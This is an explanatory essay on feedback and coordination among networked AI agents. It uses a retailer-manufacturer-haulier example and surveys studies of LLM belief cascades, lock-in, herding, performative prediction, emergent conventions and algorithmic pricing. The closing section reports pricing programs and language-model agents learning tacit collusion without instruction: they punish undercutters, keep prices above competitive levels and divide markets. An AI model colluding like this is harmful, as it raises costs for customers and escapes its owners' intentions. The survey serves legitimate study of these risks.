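Suppose that thousands of systems form links at random, each with three contacts, and that a system accepts once at least 30 per cent of its contacts have accepted. One accepting contact is a third of the total, which is enough. The first system to accept therefore leads all three of its contacts to accept, and each of those leads two more to do the same. If every system has a fourth contact, one acceptance is only 25 per cent of the total, so none of the first system's contacts accepts and the spread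 stops.

When one contact is enough to persuade a member, extra links always raise *R*. When members respond only after a certain share of their contacts have, extra links also make each contact count for less, so they can stop a spread. In Watts's model, members differ in how many contacts they have. A cascade can grow from a single member only if the members that one contact can persuade are numerous enough to form a connected group. Large cascades therefore need an intermediate number of links, because the network is in pieces if there are too few and hardly anyone responds to a single contact if there are too many.

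The pattern of links also affects whether acceptance spreads. Suppose the systems with four contacts form a ring, each linked to the nearest two on either side, and two neighbours accept. The next system along has both of them among its four contacts, so 50 per cent of its contacts have accepted and it accepts too. The same happens with the system after that, and acceptance spreads all the way round. In a large random network, two accepting systems rarely have a contact in common, so two early acceptances usually spread no further. A network in which a system's contacts tend to be linked to each other is called clustered, and trade within one region or industry may well be clustered.

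### Thresholds in language-model agents

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured how an agent's probability of accepting a claim changes with the number of peers who have accepted it. They gave an agent a claim such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim, and asked it to adopt or decline. They calculated the probability of each answer from the model's internal scores, and repeated this for every number of accepting peers from zero to ten.

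The resulting curves were S-shaped. Acceptance was unlikely with few endorsements, rose steeply around a threshold and then levelled off. At a plausible temperature, three endorsements from peers labelled "professional meteorologists" raised the probability to one half. When the prompt called the peers "people known for spreading rumors", the threshold was 9.4 endorsements, interpolated between nine and ten.

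The agent's instructions had an even larger effect. An agent with a credulous persona accepted a claim after one endorsement, while agents with sceptical personas never accepted any. The standard persona described an agent that tended to accept a claim if enough trusted peers did, unless the claim was clearly false. That description already includes a threshold, so the experiment is better evidence about what moves a threshold than about whether models have one by default.

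Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 agents on a network and made about 12 per cent of them believers in a claim of 36°C, which they chose because it was close to the point where spread becomes difficult. The other agents repeatedly decided whether to believe it as their contacts changed their minds. The claim reached 67 per cent of the agents on average on a clustered ring, where each agent had six contacts, and 43 per cent on a nearly random network with the same number of links. The figures were 83 and 65 per cent in a second model, and 62 and 48 per cent with claims about commuting times.

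Clustering helps a claim only when acceptance is very unlikely without reinforcement and very likely with it, according to work by Wan and colleagues cited by Banerjee and Moghaddas. Chance also matters near the tipping point. In a related experiment, identical settings sometimes led most of the network to accept the claim and sometimes very little of it.

### Agreement that outlasts the pressure

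In another experiment, agents could also give up a belief. At each step, the researchers told every believer how many of its ten peers still accepted the claim and asked whether it would keep or abandon the belief. Some agents were permanent believers, which put pressure on the others. The researchers raised the share of permanent believers in steps from zero to 40 per cent, then lowered it back to zero.

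The claim needed substantial pressure to spread, but once it had spread, the whole network kept believing it as the pressure fell, even when no permanent believers remained. This is lock-in, a state that lasts after the pressure that produced it has gone.

The gap between the two paths was widest for the least plausible claim. The area between the curves was 0.067 for 22°C, 0.096 for 35°C and 0.252 for 45°C. An implausible claim takes more pressure to establish but holds just as firmly afterwards. In the second model, the plausible claim showed no gap because it spread without pressure.

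This happens because, once every agent believes a claim, each one reads in its prompt that all ten of its peers still accept it, and nothing else there counts against it. If firms' systems behaved this way, customers' systems would keep confirming a supplier's false forecast to one another even after the supplier withdrew it.

Lock-in between firms is likely to be weaker than in the simulation, because the simulated agents never learned what the weather turned out to be, whereas a retailer that keeps ordering too much will see its stockroom fill up. Lock-in is more likely where results come back slowly or where nobody can trace them to the original suggestion. The experiment was also small and artificial. It had 30 agents and a single claim with no competing claim, and its two models had 3 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

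### Does the shape of the network matter?

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) ran much larger simulations, with 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose one of two words and scored if their words matched. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and none had any incentive to make the whole population agree. For earlier work, some of the researchers had compiled tables of how four language models respond to each possible memory. The simulations used these tables to avoid millions of calls to a model.

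In three of the four models, populations agreed fastest when every agent could meet every other and slowest when each agent had only four contacts. The largest difference between the two was about twelvefold. With 16 contacts each, agreement in the slowest of these models took at most 1.8 times as long as in the fully connected population, so a moderate number of links works nearly as well as a complete set.

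The researchers then started with a population that had settled on one word and added committed agents that always used the other. They looked for the smallest share of committed agents that would overturn the convention at least half the time. On the network with the most unequal numbers of contacts, the median share was 3 per cent when the committed agents sat at the best-connected positions, or hubs. It was 16 per cent when the researchers placed them at random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest contacts. By analogy, a haulier whose planner sends offers to hundreds of shops could shift a shared practice far more easily than any one of those shops could. The analogy is loose, since the agents were only matching words.

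Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He measured how eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters changed their stated confidence in a claim after hearing a peer's, then used the results to simulate 10,000 agents on 27 networks. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the population's final average confidence. The choice of model and the wording of messages mattered much more. For one model, average confidence ended at 0.30 when peers spoke assertively and 0.61 when they hedged. After an exchange, a model's confidence often moved away from its peer's or past it, which would not happen if models averaged the two opinions, as the usual theory assumes.

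The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Dhayalkar studied where a population ends up, and the results from Passaro and colleagues mostly match his on that point. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won on every network. In their study, network shape mainly affected speed and how easily a minority could overturn a convention. Dhayalkar found that stubborn agents scattered opinion instead of winning others over, but they made up at most 10 per cent of his populations. Passaro and colleagues typically needed 16 per cent to overturn a convention when the minority was placed at random.

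How much a network's shape matters may also depend on whether the agents' interests conflict. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) found that shape made no detectable difference in games where the agents' interests aligned, but affected the outcome in every game where they conflicted. The worst networks were reliably those with separate groups joined through a bottleneck. The retailer and the haulier both want the water delivered but disagree about the price, so a network of such firms falls somewhere between the two kinds of game.

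### Predicting a cascade

How far a suggestion will spread should be predictable from the acceptance curves and the shape of the network. Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, using networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post. Each agent saw the post, how many accounts it followed and how many of those had shared the post. They had separately measured the same model's answers by asking it 200 times for each combination.

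An agent's response depended on the number of contacts who shared a post as well as the fraction. When an agent saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post, it shared the post at most 1 per cent of the time. When it saw 20 of 100 do so, it shared the post between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Watts's rule uses only the fraction, so it does not describe this model well. Banerjee and Moghaddas also told their agents the fraction of believing contacts as a number out of ten. If their models respond to the number of contacts too, their cascade sizes could be wrong, mainly on networks where some agents have many more contacts than others.

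Watts's condition for large cascades still held. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent passed it on 82 per cent of the time if it was the post supporting gun rights, and at most 23 per cent of the time if it was any of the other three. On a sparse network, only the gun-rights post's reach jumped, to about 73 per cent of the agents once 1.6 per cent had shared it at the start.

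A refusal was not final in these simulations, because an agent that declined had another chance each time one more contact shared. If *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on are its chances of sharing at each count of contacts, the probability that it has shared by the time *n* contacts have is

1 − (1 − *f*(1)) × (1 − *f*(2)) × … × (1 − *f*(*n*))

If the chances of acceptance at three successive contacts were 10, 20 and 30 per cent (invented figures), the chance of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent. A firm that sets a low acceptance rate for each suggestion may therefore still accept most of them eventually if its partners keep asking.

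Predictions that used the response at each number of contacts closely matched the full simulations, including the points at which cascades took off. Using an average over all numbers of contacts instead gave wrong predictions, and the error grew as contacts became more unequally distributed. These predictions were too high for some posts and too low for others, so no standard correction would fix them.

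Baumann and Starnini point out that the close match is expected because their agents had no memory and responded only to what the researchers had measured. Trading systems keep records of their partners and change their settings, and their owners rarely publish the records or the settings. Predicting a cascade among them would require a map of the links and a measured response for each kind of system. The retailer could measure its own ordering system's responses, but it would need the manufacturer's and the haulier's cooperation to measure theirs.

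## How feedback makes the network sustain itself

After one round among the three firms, the ordering system has raised its order from 100 cases to 120, and it sends the larger order to the scheduler. Whether the increase grows, shrinks or stays the same depends on how strongly each system responds to a change in the one before it.

### Loop gain

The influence of one system on another is the change in the second divided by the change in the first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the scheduler adds 9 cases to its run for every 10 the retailer adds to its order. The route planner adds 12 cases to the load it offers at a discount for every 10 added to the run, and the ordering system adds 11 to its next order for every 10 added to that load. The three influences are then 0.9, 1.2 and 1.1.

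An order that is 10 cases above normal therefore adds 9 cases to the run, 10.8 to the discounted load and 11.88 to the next order. The loop gain, the factor by which a change has grown or shrunk when it returns to the system that started it, is the product of the influences:

0.9 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.188

Each trip round the ring makes the change about 19 per cent larger. If nothing intervenes, the 10 extra cases become about 20 after four trips and 56 after ten. Ten trips take ten weeks if the firms exchange orders weekly, but ten minutes if their systems exchange offers every few seconds and finish a trip in a minute.

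If the manufacturer makes its scheduler more cautious, so that it adds only 7 cases for every 10, the loop gain falls to 0.7 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 0.924, and the 10 extra cases shrink to fewer than 5 after nine trips. The haulier's and the retailer's systems still enlarge every change they receive, but the loop as a whole now damps it. The haulier could have achieved the same by lowering its influence from 1.2 to 1, or the retailer by lowering its own from 1.1 to 0.9, but none of the three firms can see the loop gain.

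A gain above 1 cannot last, because real systems run into limits. The haulier's lorry holds 120 cases. Once it is full, a longer production run no longer leads to a larger offer, so the planner's influence drops to zero and the growth stops. But the order need not fall back to 100. The scheduler bottles 120 cases because the retailer ordered 120, the planner offers a discount for 120 because the scheduler announced 120, and the retailer orders 120 because of the discount. The network keeps itself at the higher level, much as the simulated agents kept believing their weather claim, until an outside cost changes one of these decisions. Here that cost is storage, since the retailer's customers still buy only 100 cases a week.

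### From a ring to a matrix

Most networks contain several loops that share members, so multiplying round one ring is not enough. The general method puts every influence into a matrix *M*, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the influence of system *j* on system *i*. If *x*(*t*) lists how far each system is from its normal level at step *t*, then

*x*(*t*+1) = *M x*(*t*)

An eigenvalue of *M* is a factor by which the matrix multiplies every change in a particular pattern equally. The largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, called the spectral radius, determines how fast changes grow or shrink over many steps. They die out if it is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. For the first ring it is the cube root of 1.188, or about 1.059, because a full trip around the ring takes three steps.

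The matrix can show growth that checking each loop separately would miss. In the cautious version of the ring, the gain is 0.924. If the route planner also sends the scheduler data on spare lorry space, and the scheduler adds 2 cases to its run for every 10 spaces, this creates a second, shorter loop between them with a gain of 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. Each loop damps changes when it runs alone, but together they give a spectral radius of about 1.06, so changes grow.

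Adding members can also push the spectral radius above 1, even if no existing link becomes stronger. If each of four systems has an influence of 0.3 on each of the other three, the spectral radius is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Adding a fifth system with the same links raises it to 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

This analysis is a linear approximation that treats each influence as a fixed number. That is reasonable for small changes but wrong for large ones, which run into capacity limits, approval limits and acceptance thresholds. A spectral radius above 1 means that a small change will grow at first, but does not show how far. A radius below 1 means that small changes fade, though a large shock could still push enough systems over their thresholds to move the whole network. If some influences are negative, a change can also come back reversed, which is one source of the oscillations that interacting optimisers produce.

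### An attempt to measure the matrix

Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, tried to measure a matrix of this kind for language-model agents. Three copies of DeepSeek-chat judged one another's work. One had instructions to favour step-by-step reasoning, one to favour evidence, and the third had neutral instructions. Each agent kept weights on five ways of answering. In each round, an agent answered a task in two of these ways and another agent picked the better answer. The first agent then raised the weight of the winning way by 8 per cent and cut the weight of the losing one by 4 per cent. Liu took the change in the weights after 20 rounds, relative to their starting size, as the judge's influence.

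The six influences averaged between 0.14 and 0.30, and the spectral radius of the matrix was 1.391. The radius was 1.296 for a mixed group of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both groups meet Liu's criterion, which is that preferences cascade through a fully connected group when the radius exceeds 1.

Liu set every agent's influence on itself to 1, so any positive influence between the agents, however weak, puts the radius above 1. Liu acknowledges this and calls the criterion "nearly tautological" for fully connected networks. Without the self-influence, the two groups' radii are 0.391 and 0.296, and by the usual threshold, changes in both groups would die out. Liu maintains that this redefinition does not change how the groups are classified, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

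Liu assumed a self-influence of 1, which means that an agent's own shift never fades. That could be true of some systems, but Liu did not measure the value.

Liu's control experiment raises a further doubt. When coin flips replaced the judges, the weights moved by 0.169 on average, against 0.149 with the real judges of the mixed group, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.589). In an earlier control, the weights moved more with the real judges than with coin flips, 0.202 against 0.134, but with only six pairs on each side that difference was not significant either. The measure records how far the weights moved but not in which direction, so random drift counts as influence. The coin-flip matrix had a spectral radius of about 1.19, which meets the stated criterion for a cascade.

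The figure closest to a loop gain comes from another part of the study, in which Liu had the first agent judge the second, the second judge the third and the third judge the first, a ring like that of the three firms. The product of the three influences averaged 0.013 over four runs, so little more than 1 per cent of a change would return to the agent where it began. When all three agents judged one another at once, the diversity of their methods, measured by entropy, fell by between 0.9 and 1.6 per cent in a single run. The study is a useful template for measuring influences between agents, but it is poor evidence that such groups amplify changes.

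### A loop through a shared count

Agents can also influence one another without exchanging messages, by reading and changing the same number, such as a market price or a bestseller ranking. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues created such a loop with song recommendations. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let participants sample and download 48 unknown songs. Some participants could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

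The new version used 48 freshly generated songs and 13 language models. Each model supplied the agents for 17 separate worlds. In one world, 1,440 agents saw only the song titles, in random order. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each. In eight of them, the agents also saw how many recommendations each song had received (weak influence). In the other eight, they saw these counts and the titles were sorted by them (strong influence). That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

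The agents acted one at a time. Each had a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and recommended as many of the songs as it liked. Every recommendation added one to the count that the next agent saw.

To measure how far the counts pulled a population away from its own judgement, the researchers compared each song's share of recommendations in an influenced world, *p*, with its share in the world without counts, *q*:

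*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ log( *p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ )

The sum runs over all songs, and *D* is zero when the two sets of shares are the same. If independent agents would give two songs half of the recommendations each, but an early lead changes the shares to 80 and 20 per cent, *D* is about 0.19 with natural logarithms.

The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The ratio falls because ordering the list by popularity changed people's behaviour much more than the models'. People tend to look at the top of a long list, whereas most of the models picked about equally from every position when the order was random.

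Under strong influence, songs' shares among the first 30 agents predicted their shares among the remaining 690 better than their independent appeal did in all 13 models. The effect was most extreme in Google's small Gemma 3 4B, where the later shares had a correlation of 0.998 with the early shares and 0.118 with independent appeal, so songs that happened to start well stayed ahead almost regardless of their lyrics.

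Human crowds partly corrected themselves. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked whether popularity moved closer to independent appeal. In the original human data, it did in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the models, the changes went in both directions, and under strong influence they averaged close to zero. A mistaken lead shrinks only if later agents' own judgement outweighs the count, which apparently did not happen for most of these models. The researchers note that correction might still occur in sequences longer than 720 agents.

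More capable models were less susceptible. The correlation between divergence and a composite index of ability was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, the latter just short of conventional significance. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, and Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much as people. This is some evidence that more capable models defer less, a point on which the conformity studies disagree. But the sample was only 13 models, and the more capable ones were mostly also the ones that reason before answering, so the effects of capability and reasoning are hard to separate. Lower susceptibility did not reliably lead to self-correction.

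The study's design limits how far its results apply to trade between firms. Every population consisted of copies of one model, which share the same leanings, while the systems of separate firms differ. The agents read lyrics instead of hearing music, and they had nothing to lose by recommending a bad song. Letting them examine 12 songs instead of four reduced the divergence, though the main patterns remained. The human comparison is loose, since people heard different songs, chose how many to sample and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. The multiples of nine and four are therefore best read as a sign that these models herded more than people did. The comparison among the models is firmer, because they all did the same task.

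### Learning from data that the system itself changed

A learning system can close a loop without any partner, because its decisions affect the data from which it will learn next. Researchers call this performative prediction. Suppose the retailer gives water more shelf space when it forecasts higher sales, and more shelf space sells more water, so that weekly sales are

60 + 0.4 × forecast

A forecast of 120 produces sales of 108. The system retrains and forecasts 108, which produces sales of 103.2, and with repeated retraining both numbers approach 100. At that point the forecast and the sales agree, and retraining changes nothing. A model at this point is usually called performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data it helps to produce.

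*Performative Prediction* (2020) worked out when repeated retraining reaches a stable point, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the condition as

*ε* < *γ* / *β*

The sensitivity *ε* is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The strong convexity *γ* measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting. The smoothness *β* limits how much a small change in the model or the data can alter the slope of the loss. A high *γ* keeps the model near its best setting, while a high *ε* or *β* lets that setting move further.

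In the retailer's case, with half the squared error as the loss, *γ* and *β* are both 1 and *ε* is 0.4. Each retraining leaves 0.4 of the previous error, so this one-member loop has a loop gain of 0.4. If shelf space mattered so much that sales were 1.2 × forecast − 20, 100 would still be a point of agreement, but a forecast of 101 would lead to sales of 101.2, and each retraining would move the forecast further from 100.

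The condition depends on assumptions that real systems often break. The 2020 result needs a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not generally have, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can converge without it under a slightly different assumption about how the data respond. The continuity assumption is more worrying because, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out, the process can quickly destabilise when a small change in the model makes the data jump. Approval limits create such jumps. If the limit is 25 per cent, an order that rises by 26 per cent waits for a person instead of going through at once.

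A stable point can also be a bad one. If the shop stocks exactly what the system forecasts, it cannot sell more than that. When customers want 100 cases and the system forecasts 80, the shop stocks and sells 80, so sales match the forecast exactly. The same happens with any forecast up to 100, so the loop gain is exactly 1 and an error neither grows nor fades.

*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation by Ensign and colleagues of the same kind of error in policing. A program sent officers to the districts where it predicted the most crime, the officers recorded the crimes they discovered there, and the program learned from those records. Over time, the simulated distribution of crime moved far from the historical one. The remedy was to give discovered crimes less weight the more likely the program was to send officers to that district. A retailer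 could similarly give less weight to sales that resulted from its own promotions, or mark the weeks when the shelf was empty.

### When several systems learn at once

Systems that share a market change one another's data. Suppose two retailers each forecast their own sales, and the manufacturer advertises more when the two forecasts rise. A forecast that is 10 cases too high adds 4 cases to that retailer's own sales, as before, and 7 to the other retailer's. Either forecast would converge if the other stayed fixed. But if both are 10 cases too high, each retailer's sales are 4 + 7 = 11 cases above the stable level, and retraining moves both forecasts further from it. The largest eigenvalue of the two-by-two matrix of these effects is 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1.

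Now suppose the retailers compete for the same customers, so that when one raises its forecast, the other loses 7 cases. The eigenvalue is still 1.1, but it now belongs to a pattern in which one forecast rises as the other falls. The retailer that starts slightly ahead pulls further ahead, much as songs with an early lead did, and the data seem to justify both forecasts at every step.

*Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) lists three conditions that existing proofs for several learners rely on. The game between the learners must be strongly monotone, which roughly means that they would be drawn to a single joint solution if the data stayed fixed. Their losses must be smooth, and the data must not change faster than some fixed multiple of the change in the models. The paper drops the smoothness condition and uses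 a gradient-based measure of sensitivity instead. The subtitle of *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) goes from global stability to chaos, which suggests that the outcome may be worse than slow convergence when such conditions fail.

In *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of equilibrium that the learners could reach. At a performatively stable equilibrium, no learner would change its model given the current data. At a Nash equilibrium, no learner would change its model even after accounting for how the change would alter the data. They show that ordinary repeated retraining finds stable equilibria under mild assumptions, while efficient methods for finding Nash equilibria exist only when the game is monotone. Firms that simply retrain every week can therefore settle into a lasting state that some of them would leave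 if they understood how their own models affect the data.

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, combine a network and a retraining loop in one model. People pass information to one another and also take some from an AI system, which then trains on what people are saying. Errors die out if *m* + *b* is below 1, where

*m* = (1 − *δ*)(1 − *μ*)*α* and *b* = (1 − *δ*)*μ*(1 − *κ*)

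Here *α* is the factor by which people amplify errors when they pass them on, *δ* the share of errors that checking removes, *μ* the share of information that comes from the AI system, and *κ* the share of that system's errors that a filter removes beforehand.

If *α* = 1.2, *δ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.3 and there is no filter, *m* is 0.756 and *b* is 0.27. If the AI system kept making the same mistakes and never retrained, the growth of errors would depend only on *m*, and errors would level off because *m* is below 1. With retraining, growth depends on *m* + *b*, which is 1.026, so errors grow. A filter that removed 10 per cent of the AI system's errors would bring the sum just below 1.

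Without an AI system, people in this example would multiply errors by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 per round. Under these formulas, retraining can make errors grow instead of shrink only where they would already grow among people alone. Bos and Bosi present the model as a first-order approximation for small errors and do not test it on data.

Data are scarce in this field. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, only a handful of studies of recommender systems have examined the feedback loop itself. Studying the loop requires a record over time of what the system recommended, how users reacted and when the system retrained on those reactions. Public datasets usually hold only the users' choices, and the platforms rarely release the rest. To study links between firms, a researcher would need records from several companies.

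### Gains from joining and costs of leaving

Feedback can also draw more firms into the network. A firm gains more from connecting its systems when more of its partners have already connected theirs, so each firm that joins makes joining more attractive to the next.

Suppose a connection to a shared network costs a firm £300 a month to run and saves it £50 a month for every partner it can reach that way. Setting up the connection costs a one-off £1,200. Leaving costs a one-off £2,400, because the firm has to hire and train people to place orders by hand again. A firm that looks one year ahead will join if it has more than eight connected partners, since with eight the savings and the costs are both £4,800. Once inside, it will leave only if it has fewer than two. With one partner, it would lose £3,000 over the year by staying, which is more than the cost of leaving. With two, it would lose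 £2,400, the same as the cost of leaving.

A network in which each member has five partners would therefore never form at that size, but it can persist there even though every member loses £50 a month. This lock-in comes from money instead of beliefs, so a temporary subsidy from whoever runs the network could bring in firms that stay after the subsidy ends.

Some barriers to leaving grow with use. A retailer that moves to a new manufacturer loses the trust score it earned with the old one's scheduler. Users' skills can also decline. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine radiologists who work with an AI system for years, lose practice at reading scans unaided and confirm more of the system's suggestions, which then become its training data. Returning to unaided work gets harder each year, even if the system doesn't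 improve.

Trivedi and colleagues argue more generally that network effects, dependence on shared infrastructure and habit can make a bad arrangement hard or impossible to escape once a group has settled into it. Their position paper does not measure how hard escape would be in any actual network of AI systems. Firms that now use agent protocols may well still be able to switch them off easily, since most of those connections are recent.

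Each new member brings new influences, which can change the loop gain. In the group with influences of 0.3, the fifth system might save money for everyone and also raise the spectral radius from 0.9 to 1.2. The firms would see the savings in their accounts, but not the higher radius. A loop may also re-form after a member leaves. If the haulier withdraws, the ring breaks only until the ordering system finds another haulier whose planner offers discounts for full loads.

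Adaptation can also weaken the feedback. Trivedi and colleagues call an optimiser self-undermining when the patterns it exploits disappear because others adapt to it, and they expect others to adapt faster the more aggressively it exploits those patterns. The manufacturer's scheduler could learn that the retailer's orders swell whenever the haulier has space to fill, and that smaller orders follow. It would then stop treating the extra cases as demand and add 7 to its run for every 10 extra cases ordered, instead of 9. The manufacturer would do this to avoid bottling water too early, but the change would also lower the loop gain to 0.924, without anyone at the three firms having noticed the loop.

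## How a network can coordinate with no one in charge

Systems are coordinated when their decisions fit together because each depends on what the others have done. This can happen when systems keep adapting to one another, as the manufacturer's scheduler adapts to the retailer's orders. They do not need a shared goal, and their coordination can harm people outside the group, as when sellers keep prices high. Separately owned systems can coordinate through repeated encounters in pairs, traces they leave in a shared record, or prices.

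### Conventions from repeated encounters

A convention is a practice that everyone follows because the others do, although a different one would have worked as well. Firms' systems need many conventions. If the retailer's ordering system takes "Monday delivery" to mean before noon and the haulier's planner takes it to mean before midnight, both firms lose money until the systems use the same meaning, and it may matter little which one they use.

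Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a smaller version of the word-matching game that Passaro and colleagues later ran on large networks. They made populations of 24 copies of one language model and paired the copies at random. In each encounter, each agent picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they differed. As in the larger game, an agent remembered its last five encounters and gained points only by matching its own partners. Its prompt did not mention a population.

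Matches were rare at first, but populations of all four models came to use a single letter. Three of the models did so by the 15th round, and Llama-2, the least advanced, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also agreed, in a similar number of rounds, and so did agents that chose from all 26 letters.

In a version with only the letters Q and M, the researchers could trace how this happens. After one encounter, Llama-3.1 agents that had matched kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and agents that had not matched switched 97.3 per cent of the time. A letter with a small lead therefore produces more matches, so more agents keep it and its lead grows.

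A bias that emerged as the agents interacted helped decide which letter won. With an empty memory, Llama-3.1 agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically no different from a coin toss, but by the third encounter they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time. The bias came from how the model treated mixed memories. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Tests of single agents on their first choice would have found no bias, yet populations of every model leaned towards one letter. Likewise, the haulier might not learn which practice a group of its planners would adopt by testing one alone.

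Ashery and colleagues also measured how many committed agents, which always used the other letter, were needed to overturn a settled convention. The share ranged from 2 per cent with Llama-3, a single agent in a population of 48, to 67 per cent with Llama-2. The Llama-3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Llama-3.1 populations that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents. Experiments with people have put the tipping point at about 25 per cent.

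So no single figure for the size of a critical minority would apply to a network of firms. Agreement was also easier in the experiment than it is in trade, because every agent in a population was a copy of the same model and both partners gained equally from matching, whichever letter they chose. In trade, by contrast, the retailer would rather have its water in the morning, but the haulier's cheapest lorry may be free in the afternoon.

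Which agents interact may also determine whether a network settles on one convention or several. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents that chose their own contacts while discussing political issues split into opposed camps, but one camp dominated when the links were random or fixed. Firms choose their partners, so an industry could settle into two incompatible practices, each stable among the firms that use it.

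### Traces in a shared record

Systems that never exchange messages can still coordinate if each one changes something that the others read. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this stigmergy in 1959, after watching termites respond to the state of the nest they were building instead of to one another.

Ants do something similar with scent. In a well-known experiment from 1990, Argentine ants could cross to a new area by either of two equal branches, and each ant left scent on the branch it took. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues described the next ant's probability of taking branch A as

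*P*(A) = (*k* + *A*)ⁿ / [ (*k* + *A*)ⁿ + (*k* + *B*)ⁿ ]

where *A* and *B* are the numbers of ants that have already taken each branch. Values of about 2 for *n* and 20 for *k* fitted the ants' behaviour. If 8 of the first 10 ants took branch A, the next takes it with a probability of 62 per cent. If 80 of the first 100 did, the probability is 86 per cent. The same lead in percentage terms pulls harder once there is more scent, and the colony ends up on one branch although neither is better.

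The recommendation counts in the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues worked in the same way. Other traces spread activity out. Suppose the bottling plant publishes a timetable of loading slots and several hauliers' planners book from it. When one planner books a slot, the others choose a different hour. The lorries arrive evenly spaced, as if a dispatcher had scheduled them, though no planner has any data on the other hauliers.

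This kind of coordination needs a record that lasts long enough for others to read, and stale entries have to disappear. Scent evaporates, but a booking that a haulier never cancels will keep other lorries away from an empty bay for as long as the timetable shows it. Whoever keeps the record can change what everyone does without instructing anybody, for example by hiding the counts or shortening how long bookings last. Some groups of agents have set up their own message boards to share work in this way.

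### Prices without an agreement

A price is a very compact trace. If diesel becomes expensive, the haulier charges more and the ordering system switches to fewer, larger deliveries, although it has no data on diesel. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the function of prices is to let people act on knowledge that no one person has in full.

Visible prices can also help sellers avoid competing. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) calls prices above the competitive level supracompetitive. Sellers can reach these prices by agreeing on them, as a cartel does, or without an agreement, which is called tacit collusion.

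A small calculation shows when it can last. Suppose two hauliers each earn £60 a week at a high price. One that slightly undercuts the other takes all the business and earns £120 for a week, after which both cut their prices to cost and earn nothing. Let *δ* be the value that a haulier's pricing system puts on a pound next week compared with a pound now. Keeping the price high is worth 60 + 60*δ* + 60*δ*² + …, or 60/(1 − *δ*), so undercutting does not pay as long as

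60 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 120

which means that *δ* must be at least one half. With three hauliers sharing the same £120, each earns £40 and *δ* must be at least two thirds. With ten, it must be at least 0.9. Tacit collusion needs sellers who can see one another's prices, expect to meet again and care enough about later profits, and it gets harder as their number grows.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three other economists showed that simple pricing programs could learn to collude. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns in each situation. They did not communicate and had no instructions to collude, but they learned to charge prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to the high level. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), later studies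 found similar results when sellers take turns setting prices and when they cannot observe each other perfectly. But a program that also learns what it would have earned at other prices may end up pricing competitively.

Evidence from real markets points the same way, though it is less direct. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both firms in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that the interaction between the two programs raised margins, since better software alone should have helped a single adopter too. Another study found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. But higher prices do not prove collusion, because Brown and MacKay found that prices rise for all sellers when only some have faster pricing technology.

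Language models have since replaced the learning programs. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Fish and colleagues in which language-model agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Small changes in the wording of the prompts affected how high the prices went. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models acted as firms and chose how much of several goods to sell. Without exchanging messages, they divided the market between them, each concentrating on different goods.

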